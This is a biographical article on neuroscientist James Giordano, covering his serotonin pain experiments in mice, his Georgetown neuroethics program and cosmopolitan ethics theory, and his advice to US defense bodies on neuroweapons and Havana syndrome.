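# James Giordano: neuroscientist, Georgetown neuroethicist and defense adviser

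## Training, pain research and the move into ethics

James Giordano is an American neuroscientist and neuroethicist. He began in laboratory research on pain, later led the neuroethics program at Georgetown University Medical Center in Washington, and now heads a center at the National Defense University (NDU), the US military's university in the same city. His career matters to debates on brain science and war because he has studied the nervous system, written about the ethics of such research, and advised military bodies that might use it.

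Neuroethics has two halves, which the philosopher Adina Roskies named in 2002. The "neuroscience of ethics" is the study of how brains produce moral judgments and behavior, and the "ethics of neuroscience" is the study of how scientists, doctors and governments ought to use what they learn about brains. *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* (Martin, Becker and colleagues, 2016), which Giordano co-wrote, calls the ethics of neuroscience the field's "second tradition" and counts 1,137 papers on it from 2002 through 2014. One of its headings is dual use, which means that the same research or technology can serve both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. For example, a drug that keeps a patient with a sleep disorder awake can also keep a bomber pilot awake.

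### Education

Giordano took a bachelor's degree in physiological psychology at St Peter's College in New Jersey, a master's in neuropsychology at Norwich University in Vermont, and a PhD in biopsychology at the City University of New York. *Prof. James Giordano*, a speaker profile on the recorded-lecture site HSTalks, dates the doctorate to 1986. He then held a fellowship in neurotoxicology and neuropathology (the study of how poisons and disease damage nervous tissue) at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Later he studied bioethics and health policy at Loyola University Chicago. Envision Experience, a company that runs career programs for students, also lists a visiting fellowship in brain imaging at Harvard Medical School and Massachusetts General Hospital, but his other profiles do not include it.

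Giordano or his employers probably supplied most of these profiles, which differ in minor details. City University also awarded him an MPhil, a degree that American doctoral students often receive on the way to a PhD. HDIAC's *Dr. James Giordano, Ph.D., MPhil*, a profile from a Defense Department information center, lists the subject as philosophy of science, but CRC Press' *James Giordano* and Envision Experience list it as philosophy of psychology.

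Giordano's profiles differ on whether he has finished a German doctorate, a D.Phil. in the political philosophy of science. According to The Transmitter's *James Giordano*, a contributor page on a neuroscience news site, the Regensburg University of Applied Sciences has awarded it. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *James Giordano*, his staff profile at NDU's research arm, he is still completing it at the same institution, which the profile gives a different English name. The NDU profile appears to be the later one because it lists him as an emeritus professor at Georgetown, while the other page lists him as still in post. It is therefore safer to assume the degree was unfinished, unless someone at NDU copied an old text.

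### Serotonin and pain in mice

Serotonin carries signals between nerve cells in the brain, but platelets and immune cells also release it into damaged tissue, where it acts on the nerve endings that signal pain. One of the many proteins that serotonin (5-hydroxytryptamine, or 5-HT) binds to is the 5-HT3 receptor. *5-HT3 receptors in GtoPdb v.2023.3* (Barnes, Hales and colleagues, 2023) describes this receptor as a channel built from five subunits. When serotonin binds, the channel opens, positively charged ions flow through, and the nerve cell becomes more likely to fire. All other known serotonin receptors work through a chain of chemical signals inside the cell. An antagonist is a drug that occupies a receptor without activating it, which keeps the natural messenger from having an effect. If a 5-HT3 antagonist relieves a pain, that is some evidence that serotonin was helping to cause it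 through this receptor.

Giordano and Dyche (1989) tested three such antagonists on mice: ICS-205-930, MDL-72222 and GR-38032F. GR-38032F is now known as ondansetron, a common nausea drug. They injected each drug under the skin, at 1 to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so that the blood would carry it around the body. They also tested injections of 0.1 to 10 micrograms into the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, to put each drug next to the brain's own receptors.

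They then measured three kinds of pain. In the usual heat and pressure tests, an experimenter times how long an animal takes to pull away from a hot surface or react to a pinch, and a painkiller lengthens the delay. In a chemical test, the experimenter injects an irritant and records the stretching, licking or flinching that follows.

All three drugs reduced chemical pain when injected under the skin, and larger doses reduced it more. They did not reduce pain from heat or pressure. They reduced none of the three kinds of pain when injected into the brain. Giordano and Dyche also tested the relief with naloxone, which blocks the receptors that morphine acts on. The relief persisted, so the drugs were not working through the body's own opioids.

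The drug worked in the bloodstream but not when placed right beside receptors in the brain, which suggests that the receptors that mattered were outside the brain. Giordano and Dyche concluded that peripheral 5-HT3 receptors, those on nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, play a part in chemical pain but not in pain from heat or pressure.

The spinal cord remains a possible site of action, since a drug in the blood might also reach it and an injection into the brain tests it poorly. Later work on ondansetron makes this slightly less likely. In rats, according to *Pharmacokinetic Modeling of the Effect of Tariquidar on Ondansetron Disposition*, a transport protein limits how much of the drug enters the brain and spinal cord, so a dose under the skin would have acted mostly elsewhere.

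A second worry is that the drugs may act on more than their target. ICS-205-930 also blocks another serotonin receptor, and *The Effect of Granisetron on Sensory Detection and Pain Thresholds* reviews evidence that 5-HT3 antagonists may block sodium channels, as local anesthetics do. But a drug that simply numbed the nerves should also have dulled heat and pressure pain, and these drugs did not.

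### Mice without the receptor

Researchers could avoid the problem of impure drugs by altering genes instead. For *The 5-HT3 subtype of serotonin receptor contributes to nociceptive processing* (2002), Zeitz, Guy and colleagues bred mice that lacked a working gene for a subunit the receptor needs to function. Lead researcher Zeitz's doctoral thesis, *Molecular mechanisms of persistent pain* (2001), gives the fullest account of the experiments. It cites a 1992 rat study by Giordano and two colleagues among the earlier evidence that 5-HT3 antagonists reduce the pain caused by injected serotonin.

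The altered mice reacted normally to heat, to pinching and to dilute acid in the abdomen. They differed from ordinary mice in the formalin test, in which an experimenter injects a weak formalin solution into a paw and times the licking. Mice lick the paw in two phases. The first lasts about five minutes, as the chemical excites the nerve endings directly. Inflammation and a more excitable spinal cord sustain the second, which follows a lull and lasts around 45 minutes. Mice without the receptor licked as much as ordinary mice in the first phase and significantly less in the second. Recordings from single spinal neurons showed the same pattern. In the second phase, formalin set off an average of 4,082 impulses in ordinary mice and 784 in the altered ones. The paws swelled almost equally in both groups, by 44% and 43%, so the receptor contributed to the pain of the injury and not to the swelling.

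The 1989 study's findings on heat and pressure agree completely with those of Zeitz and colleagues. The two studies also agree that peripheral receptors matter, as Zeitz and colleagues reduced the second bout in ordinary mice by injecting ondansetron into the paw. But they also reduced it by injecting the drug into the fluid around the spinal cord, a site the 1989 study had not tested, so peripheral receptors were only partly responsible for the second bout.

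The findings on chemical pain also conflict somewhat. Giordano and Dyche classed their chemical test as acute, yet the altered mice had normal acute responses to both acid and formalin. The conflict may partly reflect terminology, because an irritant that acts for many minutes resembles the persistent pain in the later study more than the brief pain of a pinch. Mice born without a receptor may also develop other ways of performing its function, or the drugs used in 1989 may have had effects beyond the 5-HT3 receptor.

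Researchers now broadly accept that the receptor can intensify lasting pain. *The Role of Descending Pain Modulation in Chronic Primary Pain*, a 2019 review, bases that conclusion largely on the altered mice and sets aside some early reports that activating the receptor relieved pain. But in 2022, *5-HT3 Receptors in Rat Dorsal Root Ganglion Neurons* still called two decades of results "partly contradictory", because drugs that activate the receptor relieve pain in some experiments and worsen it in others.

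One reason is that serotonin's effect depends on where it acts and on the state of the nerves there. In the animal studies summarized in *Classic Psychedelics for Treating Chronic Pain* (2026), serotonin tends to increase pain in the tissues and to reduce it when injected at the spinal cord. The effect can reverse even in the spinal cord. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) describes a nerve injury experiment in which a faulty chloride transporter, a protein that moves chloride ions across the cell membrane, caused serotonin to amplify pain instead of reducing it. *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States* (Almeida and Tavares, 2026) treats this dependence on the body's condition as a general principle of how the brain increases or reduces pain.

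The antagonists have disappointed as painkillers. Their established use is to treat nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy, according to *Tapping into 5-HT3 Receptors to Modify Metabolic and Immune Responses*. Tropisetron, the modern name of ICS-205-930, has eased pain in some people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, but *Association of the Serotonin and Kynurenine Pathways as Possible Therapeutic Targets* (2024) calls the receptor's role in the illness "elusive". For irritable bowel syndrome, *How Serotonin Level Fluctuation Affects the Effectiveness of Treatment* cites a trial of 125 patients in which ondansetron did not relieve abdominal pain and a 1996 study in which it helped. Zeitz's explanation for such results was that most of the slow, unmyelinated fibers that carry pain lack the receptor, so blocking it does not affect their signals. She suggested combining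 the antagonists with drugs that act on those fibers.

### From pain to ethics

Giordano appears to have been working at Drake University in Iowa around 1990, which none of the profiles above mention. There is little record of his career between the early 1990s and Georgetown, and his publications are a better guide to those years than his biographies. In the 1992 rat study, he was still working on serotonin and inflammation. By 2008 he was writing about the morality of treating pain. The fourth part of *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* lists a 2008 paper by Niebrój, Jadamus-Niebrój and Giordano on a "moral grounding" for pain medicine, and a 2009 paper by McGrew and Giordano on accepting responsibility for the care of patients with chronic pain.

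The nature of pain suggests why a pain researcher might move into ethics. Experimenters measure pain in mice by what they can time or count. But a person whose back has hurt for ten years may have nothing comparable to show, so the doctor has to decide how far to trust the patient's report. In his research statement for CRC Press, Giordano lists the "disease-illness continuum of chronic pain" under medical philosophy and bioethics. Disease here means the fault in the body that a doctor can find, and illness means what the patient lives through. Next to it he lists "the neurophilosophy of suffering and the phenomenal 'self'", the self as a person experiences it from within. The same statement includes laboratory and clinical work on how the nervous system responds to pain, so he took up ethics without giving up the science.

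Other researchers have studied the same problem from the patient's side. According to *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering* (2026), agreement has grown since the 1980s that biology alone cannot account for the suffering in chronic pain, and that researchers have to ask people about their experience. People who are asked may still not be believed. In *Reflections on Epistemic Injustice to Advance Person-Centred Care*, Gabathuler, Würth and colleagues (2025) analyzed interviews with twenty people in Switzerland who had chronic pain, and found that they felt dismissed or misunderstood in medical care. The sample is too small to show how common this experience is, but the interviews show how patients can be affected when someone else has to judge their pain.

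In an interview in *Ethical considerations in the globalization of medicine* (Giordano, 2013), Giordano argued more broadly that neuroscience has ethical problems of its own because nobody has explained how consciousness or mind arises in the brain, and because much about how brains work, including what counts as a normal one, remains unknown. People must therefore decide what to do with the knowledge they have and what to do about the knowledge they lack. A doctor treating chronic pain faces both decisions at once, since the patient needs help before anyone can fully explain the pain.

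He extended the concern to animals, the subjects of his own early experiments. He said in the interview that research was revealing more of what animals can think and feel, and that the principles of doing good and avoiding harm apply to them too. In a 2014 paper, he and Sherry Loveless proposed using evidence about the brain, including evidence of "painience" (the capacity to feel pain), to help decide how people should treat other species. When asked in 2013 about the main ethical issues in his field, he also named the use and misuse of brain science in medicine, public life, and national security and defense.

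## The Georgetown neuroethics program, fellowships abroad and main books

### Posts at Georgetown

Giordano joined Georgetown University Medical Center in July 2005, according to LittleSis, a public database of prominent people. Its entry on him, which appears to copy his own online résumé, lists him as professor of neurology and biochemistry and chief of the Neuroethics Studies Program for the whole period up to 2020, but he seems to have reached those posts in stages. A Nour Foundation speaker biography from about 2010 gives his title as Samueli-Rockefeller Professor of Medicine and Neurosciences, as does the author note for his 2012 book on neurotechnology, reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's. By March 2013 he was chief of the program, and by 2016 his papers gave his affiliation as the departments of neurology and biochemistry. For fifteen months from July 2016 he was also chief scientist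 in the office of the university's vice president for research.

The program belongs to Georgetown's Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics. The center's profile of him, *James Giordano, PhD, DPhil(c)*, also lists two smaller roles, as head of a sub-program in military medical ethics and as co-director of a program on brain science and global health law.

He became an emeritus professor in 2025, most likely between mid-February and early September. The center still billed him as professor and chief for its online farewell event, the *2025 Pellegrino Symposium*, on February 14. By early September, his guest biography for the Information Professionals Association podcast episode *#226 James Giordano on Neurotechnology and Future Warfare* called him professor emeritus.

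Some Georgetown sources leave some doubt about that date. *MAGIS Society Ceremony Honors Faculty Excellence in Teaching and Mentorship* (Georgetown University School of Medicine, 2026) includes him among 14 retiring faculty members in May 2026. The ceremony may have taken place after he retired, or he may have kept some appointment until then. Georgetown's medical humanities page still lists him as a current professor, while another Georgetown page has "Professor Emeritus" above the same old text. Both pages have an out-of-date publication count, so neither is good evidence that he is still in post. The Pellegrino Center's profile has "emeritus" after most of his titles but still lists him as leading the military ethics sub-program, which may be an oversight.

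### What the program did

The program conducted research, offered lectures and tutorials, and hosted visiting scholars, according to the Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics' *Academic Programs*. Its projects covered the brain processes behind moral thought, attempts to define personhood, life and death through brain science, and the use of new devices in neurology, neurosurgery, psychiatry and pain care. The program also helped train doctors. PhilArchive, an index of philosophy papers, lists a 2017 article by McAdams, Hawley and Giordano on a pilot neuroethics course for neurology residents.

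Giordano described the work in Georgetown University Medical Center's *As Neuroscience Applications Expand, Neuroethics Keeps Pace* (2014). The main subject was medicine, and one of his examples was brain mapping. Researchers use scans to build a picture of the "normal" brain, which may help doctors recognize disease, but other people can use it to stigmatize anyone whose brain differs. He had a similar worry about courts. The brain works largely by inhibiting impulses, so a lawyer may be tempted to present a scan as proof that a defendant could not hold back, and Giordano called such uses "iffy".

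He also complained of "neuro-nonsense", such as the colorful brain pictures that commercial media use to impress the public. But in the same article he suggested that brain stimulation might one day control aggression and violence.

### The Potomac Institute and posts abroad

His main post outside the university was at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington-area think tank that assesses new science and technology. He chaired its academic programs from 2009, and the institute later made him vice president for them, probably in 2012 or later, since the undated announcement mentions a visiting chair he took up in 2012. He remained director of the institute's Center for Neurotechnology Studies, ran its press, and directed a consortium that worked with local universities on the ethics of brain science.

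None of his profiles mention pay. Georgetown was his employer, and the Potomac posts were executive jobs, so those were probably salaried. The rest of his academic posts were visiting, affiliate or honorary:

- In Munich, he was Fulbright visiting professor at Ludwig-Maximilians University in 2011–2012, under the US government's academic exchange program. He was also a fellow of its Human Science Center until the end of 2016.
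- At Coburg University of Applied Sciences, also in Germany, he was a distinguished visiting professor.
- At Oxford, he was a fellow in philosophical psychology at Blackfriars Hall and later a senior research associate at the university's centers for neuroethics and practical philosophy.
- In Washington, he held a visiting chair from 2012 to 2016 at Gallaudet, a university for deaf students.

He also took part in the Human Brain Project, a large European Union program of brain research and computing. His Georgetown profiles list him as leader of a task on dual-use brain science but give no dates or results. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project's ethics team issued an opinion on "responsible dual use", covering political, security, intelligence and military research. The team went further than EU policy and borrowed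 a concept that the US government applies to life-science research that people could misuse. Giordano did not co-write the article, and it is hard to know how much he contributed to the opinion.

### Neither Western ethics nor relativism

Much of Giordano's ethical writing from these years is about international research. In the 2013 interview, he argued that researchers who promise to act ethically abroad must also ask "by which ethical standards?" One mistake is to assume that Western standards apply everywhere, which he called ethical imperialism. The opposite mistake is relativism, or treating each place as its own case with no wider standard.

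In his view, both mistakes can lead to "biopower". The French philosopher Michel Foucault used this term broadly, for the ways states manage the life and health of populations. Giordano uses it more narrowly, for the use of biological goods such as medicines to dominate people or make them dependent. Imperialists gain this power by imposing their own culture, while relativists let others gain it, because they leave nobody with grounds to object when a company exploits weak local rules for profit.

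John Shook, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, helped him turn this into a theory. Shook and Giordano (2014), in *A principled and cosmopolitan neuroethics*, start from two kinds of argument about brain science, both of which need a source of values. Some people take the science as given and ask society to change, for example by punishing criminals differently because of new findings about self-control. Others judge the technology by existing social values, for example when they ask whether prisons should alter convicts' brains.

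Shook and Giordano find the usual sources inadequate. Custom settles arguments only within the society that shares it, and often fails even there because both sides can cite customs. People who appeal to human nature tend to pick out whatever they already admire. Philosophers designed theories such as utilitarianism to avoid depending on custom, but supporters of rival theories remain deadlocked.

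Shook and Giordano instead propose a new meta-ethics, an account of what morality is and how it works, based on psychology, anthropology and neuroscience. Such an account could at least eliminate some ethical theories. A theory fails if it misdescribes what people do when they act morally, gets the mental processes wrong, requires changes that people cannot make, or requires changes that would not make anyone behave better. They do not expect only one theory to remain, and they offer no complete ethical theory of their own.

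Shook and Giordano argue from science to values by way of culture. Everyone grows up in a culture, so nobody reasons from a neutral position. But people can compare cultures, borrow from them and revise their own. They conclude that a culture works properly when it helps its members do this, and fails when it keeps them ignorant of how morality works, isolates them from outsiders or teaches them to demean other peoples. They call this position a modest cosmopolitanism. It is modest because it leaves out much that other cosmopolitans have wanted, such as a world government or equal concern for every stranger.

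For practical cases they begin with the four principles that the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in Western medicine. They argue that these suit doctors and patients better than they suit people who choose to alter their own brains. If a woman rewrites most of her own memories, whose autonomy has she violated? If a treatment removed the need for sleep without side effects, where would the harm be? They therefore extend each principle:

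| Medical principle | New guideline | What it adds | A brain modification is wrong if it... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (doing good) | Empowerment | A duty to make people more able to live independent, fulfilling lives | makes a person more dependent on others |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | Non-obsolescence | A duty not to create "single-use" people, too specialized to change career or way of life | unreasonably risks limiting what a person can later become |
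| Autonomy | Self-creativity | A right to remake oneself, even into a new self | reduces a person's capacity for responsible choice or further change |
| Justice | Citizenship | A duty to secure everyone's ability to be a free, equal and active citizen | risks damaging a person's capacity for civic life |

### A brain implant trial in a poor country

In a hypothetical case, a company from a rich country wants to test a brain stimulator in a poor country, on people with severe Parkinson's disease. Surgeons will put electrodes in each patient's brain and connect them to a battery-powered unit in the chest. Someone will have to adjust the settings and look after the battery for as long as the patient uses the device. Families in the trial district decide about treatment together, and the eldest man speaks for them.

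An ethical imperialist would take each patient aside and collect a signature on the company's usual form. The patient might sign without understanding it, or offend the relatives whose care she needs. A relativist would accept the eldest man's consent, and a woman who would have refused might end up with electrodes in her brain. Shook and Giordano are suspicious of groups that keep members from learning and thinking for themselves. On their view, the company could explain the trial to the whole family, in the local language and over several visits, but the patient herself would have to understand it and be free to refuse.

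Consent leaves open what happens after the trial. In 2013 Giordano asked whether the benefits of such research would reach the people studied, and at what cost. If the company leaves, the battery eventually runs down and the tremor returns. If it stays as the only supplier, the patient depends on it for her ability to move. This is biopower in Giordano's sense, and it counts against the trial under the empowerment guideline. He preferred that the host country produce and deliver the goods itself. Here that might mean training local doctors and technicians and securing a supply of parts before the first operation. He returned to continuity of care in brain stimulation research in a 2014 paper with Rossi and Okun.

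The guidelines are less helpful if the company can promise only five years of support. A patient with no other treatment might reasonably want those five years, even if they led to dependence. Shook and Giordano rule out "unreasonable" harms, but someone still has to decide which harms are reasonable. They accept this and describe their guidelines as priorities to balance case by case.

### Objections

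The theory's weakest step is its account of a culture's proper work. Even if scientists show that people can question their customs, they cannot show by science alone that a society which discourages questioning is failing, because the word "proper" already contains a value judgment. A religious traditionalist might say that a culture's proper work is to hand down the truth intact. The values Shook and Giordano arrive at are also close to those of modern liberal democracies, so a critic could accuse them of the ethical imperialism that Giordano warned against.

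They expected this charge, and answer that they want norms that people from different cultures can agree on, perhaps for different reasons, and that cultures which reserve full moral autonomy for a few should not have a veto. This is a fair defense for anyone who shares their values, but it gives the traditionalist no scientific reason to change his mind.

The philosopher David Basser of the University of Tasmania published a response, *A meta-science for a global bioethics and biomedicine* (2017). He broadly supports the project but asks which view of biomedicine should ground the ethics. He chooses psychoneuroimmunology, the study of how behavior, nerves, hormones and the immune system affect one another. He argues that because activity in one of these systems is activity in all of them, the brain does not need a separate branch of ethics, and neuroethics should be the same thing as bioethics.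 Shook and Giordano had classed neuroethics as a sub-field of bioethics that needs some methods of its own.

Basser asks a good question, because "based on science" means little until someone specifies which science. His own answer, which reduces biomedicine to "activity switch on / activity switch off", is too general to help an ethics committee decide about the implant trial. Shook and Giordano do not appear to have published a reply.

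### Books, bibliography and journal

Several of Giordano's early books were about pain, including one in German on pain and suffering. He turned to neuroethics in general with *Scientific and Philosophical Perspectives in Neuroethics* (2010), a collection for researchers and graduate students that he edited with Bert Gordijn. It covers consciousness, mind and self, and how to use knowledge of the brain for social good. The philosopher Paul Churchland wrote a chapter on the neurobiology of the moral virtues, and Robert Blank wrote one on globalization and international policy.

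*Neurotechnology: Premises, Potential, and Problems* (2012) is about the tools developed from brain science. It contains a chapter by Giordano and the sociologist Roland Benedikter on the need for a cosmopolitan neuroethics, so the idea was in print before Giordano's article with Shook. Giordano also edited a later book on neurotechnology in national security and defense.

The fullest version of the theory is in Shook and Giordano (2025), *Bioethics and Brains*, which his NDU staff profile lists as "Brains and Bioethics". The book covers both halves of neuroethics, and its main argument is that ethical principles have to be consistent with what neuroscientists and psychologists have learned about moral thought. It goes beyond the 2014 article by discussing "neurorights", proposed legal protections for the brain and mind. In a published excerpt, Giordano and Shook apply the earlier argument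 about culture to the self, writing that nobody tries to be "an individual in the abstract", because people form themselves out of what their society and culture offer.

The four-part bibliography of neuroethics (2014–2017) covers the field in general, the neuroscience of ethics, the ethics of neuroscience, and clinical and social uses, including law and education. For the third part, Martin and colleagues searched 19 databases and four journals, and found 56 books and 134 book chapters as well as papers. They list works without rating them, so newcomers can't tell from the list which are worth reading first.

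The bibliography appeared in *Philosophy, Ethics, and Humanities in Medicine*, a journal that Giordano edited from about 2010 or earlier and where he is now editor-in-chief emeritus. The 2014 article with Shook and Basser's response both appeared there too. Editors often publish in their own journals, and this does not make the work poor, but these papers are weak evidence of how far ethicists outside his circle have taken up the theory.

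### The publication count

Giordano has over 350 peer-reviewed publications, according to his profiles at the Institute for National Strategic Studies and the Pellegrino Center. The first profile puts the number of his government reports at 25 and the second at 45. His publication total rose from over 120 in the Nour Foundation's biography to over 230 on OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, and then to over 300 on the older Georgetown pages.

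Public indexes show far fewer publications. Rankless, a site that uses data from the research index OpenAlex, lists 81 papers with about 1,300 citations. Neurotree, a database of scientists and their students, matches 44 publications to him through 2020. Neither number is reliable. Neurotree's list begins in 2003, so it lacks his serotonin experiments, and it includes a 2007 article on confidentiality that is probably by another J. Giordano.

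Many of his papers may be missing from the indexes, but 350 is more than four times the OpenAlex figure. His total may include book chapters, editorials and commentaries, which publishers do not always send for peer review. A full count from PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers, or ORCID, a registry of researchers and their work, would be a better test. Without one, "over 350" is best read as his own estimate of everything he has published, and it is doubtful that all of it was peer-reviewed.

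## Advice to defense bodies on neuroweapons and Havana syndrome

### Military posts

Giordano served in the military before he advised it. His biography in Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), a paper on brain science for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes him as a former Navy officer who worked with the Navy and Marine Corps as an aerospace physiologist, research physiologist and research psychologist. The biography gives no dates, but this service may account for some of the gap in his record before Georgetown.

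During his Georgetown years he had ties to at least seven defense bodies, according to his profiles at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, HDIAC and Defence IQ, a defense news and events company:

| Body | What it does | His role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroethics, Legal and Social Issues panel, DARPA | Advises the Pentagon's research agency on the ethics of its brain projects | Appointed member | By about 2021 |
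| Strategic Multilayer Assessment, Joint Staff | Gathers outside experts to study security problems | Senior science advisory fellow | Active in 2017 and 2021 |
| Defense Medical Ethics Center | Advises on ethics in military health care | Senior bioethicist | Before 2025 |
| Donovan Group, US Special Operations Command | Studies future conflict for the command | Senior fellow in biowarfare and biosecurity | By about 2021 |
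| Stockdale Center, US Naval Academy | Teaches and studies ethics | Distinguished fellow | Before 2025 |
| Simon Center, West Point | Teaches professional ethics to army cadets | Nonresident senior fellow | Before 2025 |
| US Naval War College | Educates serving officers | Affiliated, title unclear | 2021 |

The profiles don't give dates for the posts. Defence IQ's profile probably predates mid-2021, because it credits him with 285 papers, fewer than the 325 in the 2021 biography.

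Giordano gave advice through the DARPA panel, the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, the Defense Medical Ethics Center and the Donovan Group. His positions at the Naval Academy, West Point and the Naval War College were academic. His advice included an April 2017 teleconference in which he and Diane DiEuliis of NDU discussed neuroweapons and how governments might detect and control them. NSI's *How Developments in Brain Science Afford Military Utility* (2017) lists the teleconference. None of the profiles record what any defense body did with his advice, so his influence is hard to judge.

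### What counts as a neuroweapon

Giordano set out his main argument in "Neurotechnologies as weapons in national intelligence and defense", a 2011 paper he wrote with Rachel Wurzman, then a doctoral student. It appeared in *Synesis*, a journal that the Potomac Institute published and Giordano edited. According to a passage quoted in the institute's *"Neuroweapons" Highlighted in Latest Issue of Synesis Journal*, neurotechnologies are of military interest both as a threat to the United States and its allies and as viable weapons for the United States itself.

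Giordano defines "weapon" broadly in *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense*, a set of slides for public release. He starts from an old meaning of the word, a means of contending against another, and applies it to anything that acts on the nervous system to kill people, make them ill or disabled, or make them less aggressive and more friendly or passive. Under this definition, a drug that calmed a hostile crowd would be a weapon even if it hurt nobody.

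Giordano divides neuroweapons into "hard" and "soft". Hard weapons act on the body and include drugs, microbes and toxins. Soft weapons include intelligence, economic pressure and psychological operations. *Redefining Neuroweapons* (DeFranco, DiEuliis and Giordano, 2020) broadens both classes. It counts the economic power a country gains from brain research as soft, and improving its own troops' abilities as hard, so a stimulant given to a pilot would be a hard weapon, as nerve gas is.

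A broad definition of neuroweapons helps planners who are afraid of missing a threat. But it also makes it easy to show that neuroweapons already exist, because it includes propaganda and nerve gas, which are no evidence for the newer devices. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Gizmodo that commanders have always had the same aims and only their instruments have changed. The Prussians tried giving their soldiers cocaine in the 19th century, and the British considered using LSD on enemy forces during the Cold War.

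Giordano edited *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense: Practical Considerations, Neuroethical Concerns* (2014), which has chapters on soldiers' resilience, military medicine and law, as well as one on "neuroskepticism". A chapter by Wurzman and Giordano covers neuroweapons and "NEURINT", the use of brain science in intelligence work.

### Preparing or refusing

In *On the need for neurotechnology in the national intelligence and defense agenda*, Forsythe and Giordano called brain science critical to national security. They saw plenty of research but little understanding of how to use it for useful and ethical purposes. They argued for preparedness, but not for stockpiling neuroweapons.

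In his later work, Giordano's main reason for preparing is that others will not hold back. DeFranco and colleagues give an example from gene editing. In March 2019 a World Health Organization committee called it irresponsible to make heritable changes to human genes, and proposed a central registry of research. Three months later a Russian scientist announced plans to implant edited embryos in women. DeFranco and colleagues support the committee, but conclude that such appeals may not be enough. They also want governments to update weapons treaties, because an edited microbe might "side-step" the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

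They probably overstate that gap. The convention already bans biological agents and toxins made for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production", so a microbe edited for use as a weapon would be illegal. The convention's lack of inspectors is a greater weakness. The argument for new rules is stronger for devices, which neither the biological nor the chemical weapons treaty was written to cover.

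Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, worry more about what the US military might do with brain science. DARPA alone received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience in 2011. The military may adopt methods that do not work, because commanders want something they can deploy and scientists need time to test it. Companies were already offering US agencies lie detection by brain scan, although many scientists disputed its validity. Interrogators might also want to use oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust, as a truth drug, but nobody had shown that it was one, and the Chemical Weapons Convention might forbid its use. Soldiers are also at risk, because military law requires them to accept treatments that make them fit for duty.

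Even so, Tennison and Moreno reject a complete break with the military, because the same research might continue in secret, where the public could not question it. They would rather have scientists help write the rules, as nuclear scientists did when they campaigned for test bans. Giordano largely agrees with them on this.

These sources differ more on how soon the science will become useful. DeFranco and colleagues call the limits of current gene editing little more than "speed bumps". Rickli, Knappe and colleagues, in *The Brain as a Battlefield*, consider defense neurotechnologies to be at an early stage, with uncertain benefits. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes military use as increasingly likely in the near future. That supports Giordano's call for early oversight but also suggests he was too quick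 to describe the threat as already present.

Some scientists would refuse such work. Curtis Bell, a neuroscientist, asked colleagues to sign a pledge against applying their research to torture or aggressive war. According to *Battle of wits*, a 2011 article in the student newspaper The Manitoban, the pledge also opposed coercive manipulation, such as using drugs to cause pain, anxiety or unwarranted trust. A drug that creates unwarranted trust is a neuroweapon under Giordano's definition, so Bell was asking scientists not to help make some of the weapons that Giordano and Wurzman thought viable for the American arsenal.

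The pledge would still let a signer work on detecting or treating an attack. Its weakness is dual use, because a scientist who publishes a paper on how a hormone affects trust cannot control who reads it. American preparedness may encourage the race it is supposed to guard against, because rival countries can't easily tell research on defenses from research on weapons. Oversight would reduce this danger only if other governments could see it working, which is difficult when so much military research is secret.

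### From devices to data

The soft weapons Giordano describes overlap with what military writers now call cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to gain an advantage in conflict by changing how people perceive, interpret, decide and act. Such efforts can use something as ordinary as a false story, but Giordano is particularly concerned about data on brains and genes.

DeFranco and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with a person's records to change how others treat that person, for example by making an official appear mentally ill. They also warn that someone could study the records to design a harm tailored to one person or group. They point to a center in Nanjing, China, that was to sequence 400,000 to 500,000 genetic samples a year, and suggest that such collections could speed up the development of neuroweapons.

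The first danger doesn't require any advance in brain science, because hackers already break into medical databases. The second depends on links between genes and behavior that are mostly weak and hard to use to predict what one person will do. A large genetic database also has obvious medical uses, so its existence is poor evidence of a weapons program.

### What Giordano concluded about Havana

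Havana syndrome is a good test of Giordano's advice because officials asked him a specific question and other experts later studied the same events. In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began to report strange sounds, pressure in the head, dizziness and headaches. Some never fully recovered. The US government calls such cases anomalous health incidents. State Department officials asked Giordano in early 2017 to help explain them, according to the 2022 CNN documentary *Immaculate Concussion, The Truth Behind Havana Syndrome*, in which he appears.

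He told CNN that the process was to ask what could cause such symptoms, and then which cause was most probable. He called this abduction, the philosophical term for reasoning to the best available explanation. The answer was "probably some form of directed energy", meaning a concentrated beam of electromagnetic energy such as microwaves. He had been less specific in 2018. *Havana Syndrome* (Mothershead, Dembek and colleagues, 2023) quotes him from that year as naming electromagnetic pulses "and/or hypersonic generation", presumably some kind of sound.

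Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, can fail if the true cause is not among those considered, or if the cases have different causes. Giordano agreed "100 percent" with the CIA that most of the later reports from around the world had a different cause from the Havana cases, and said it would surprise him if anyone had been attacked inside the White House. But he insisted that something had happened to about two dozen people in Havana, and had no doubt that an attacker could have operated there without the Cuban government's knowledge.

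He was right that directed-energy devices exist. The US Air Force has built one that drives crowds away with a painful burning sensation. Pulsed microwaves can also make a person hear sounds that nobody else hears. James Lin, an engineer at the University of Illinois Chicago, tested this on himself in the 1970s, at levels below the safety limits, and heard short zips and clicks.

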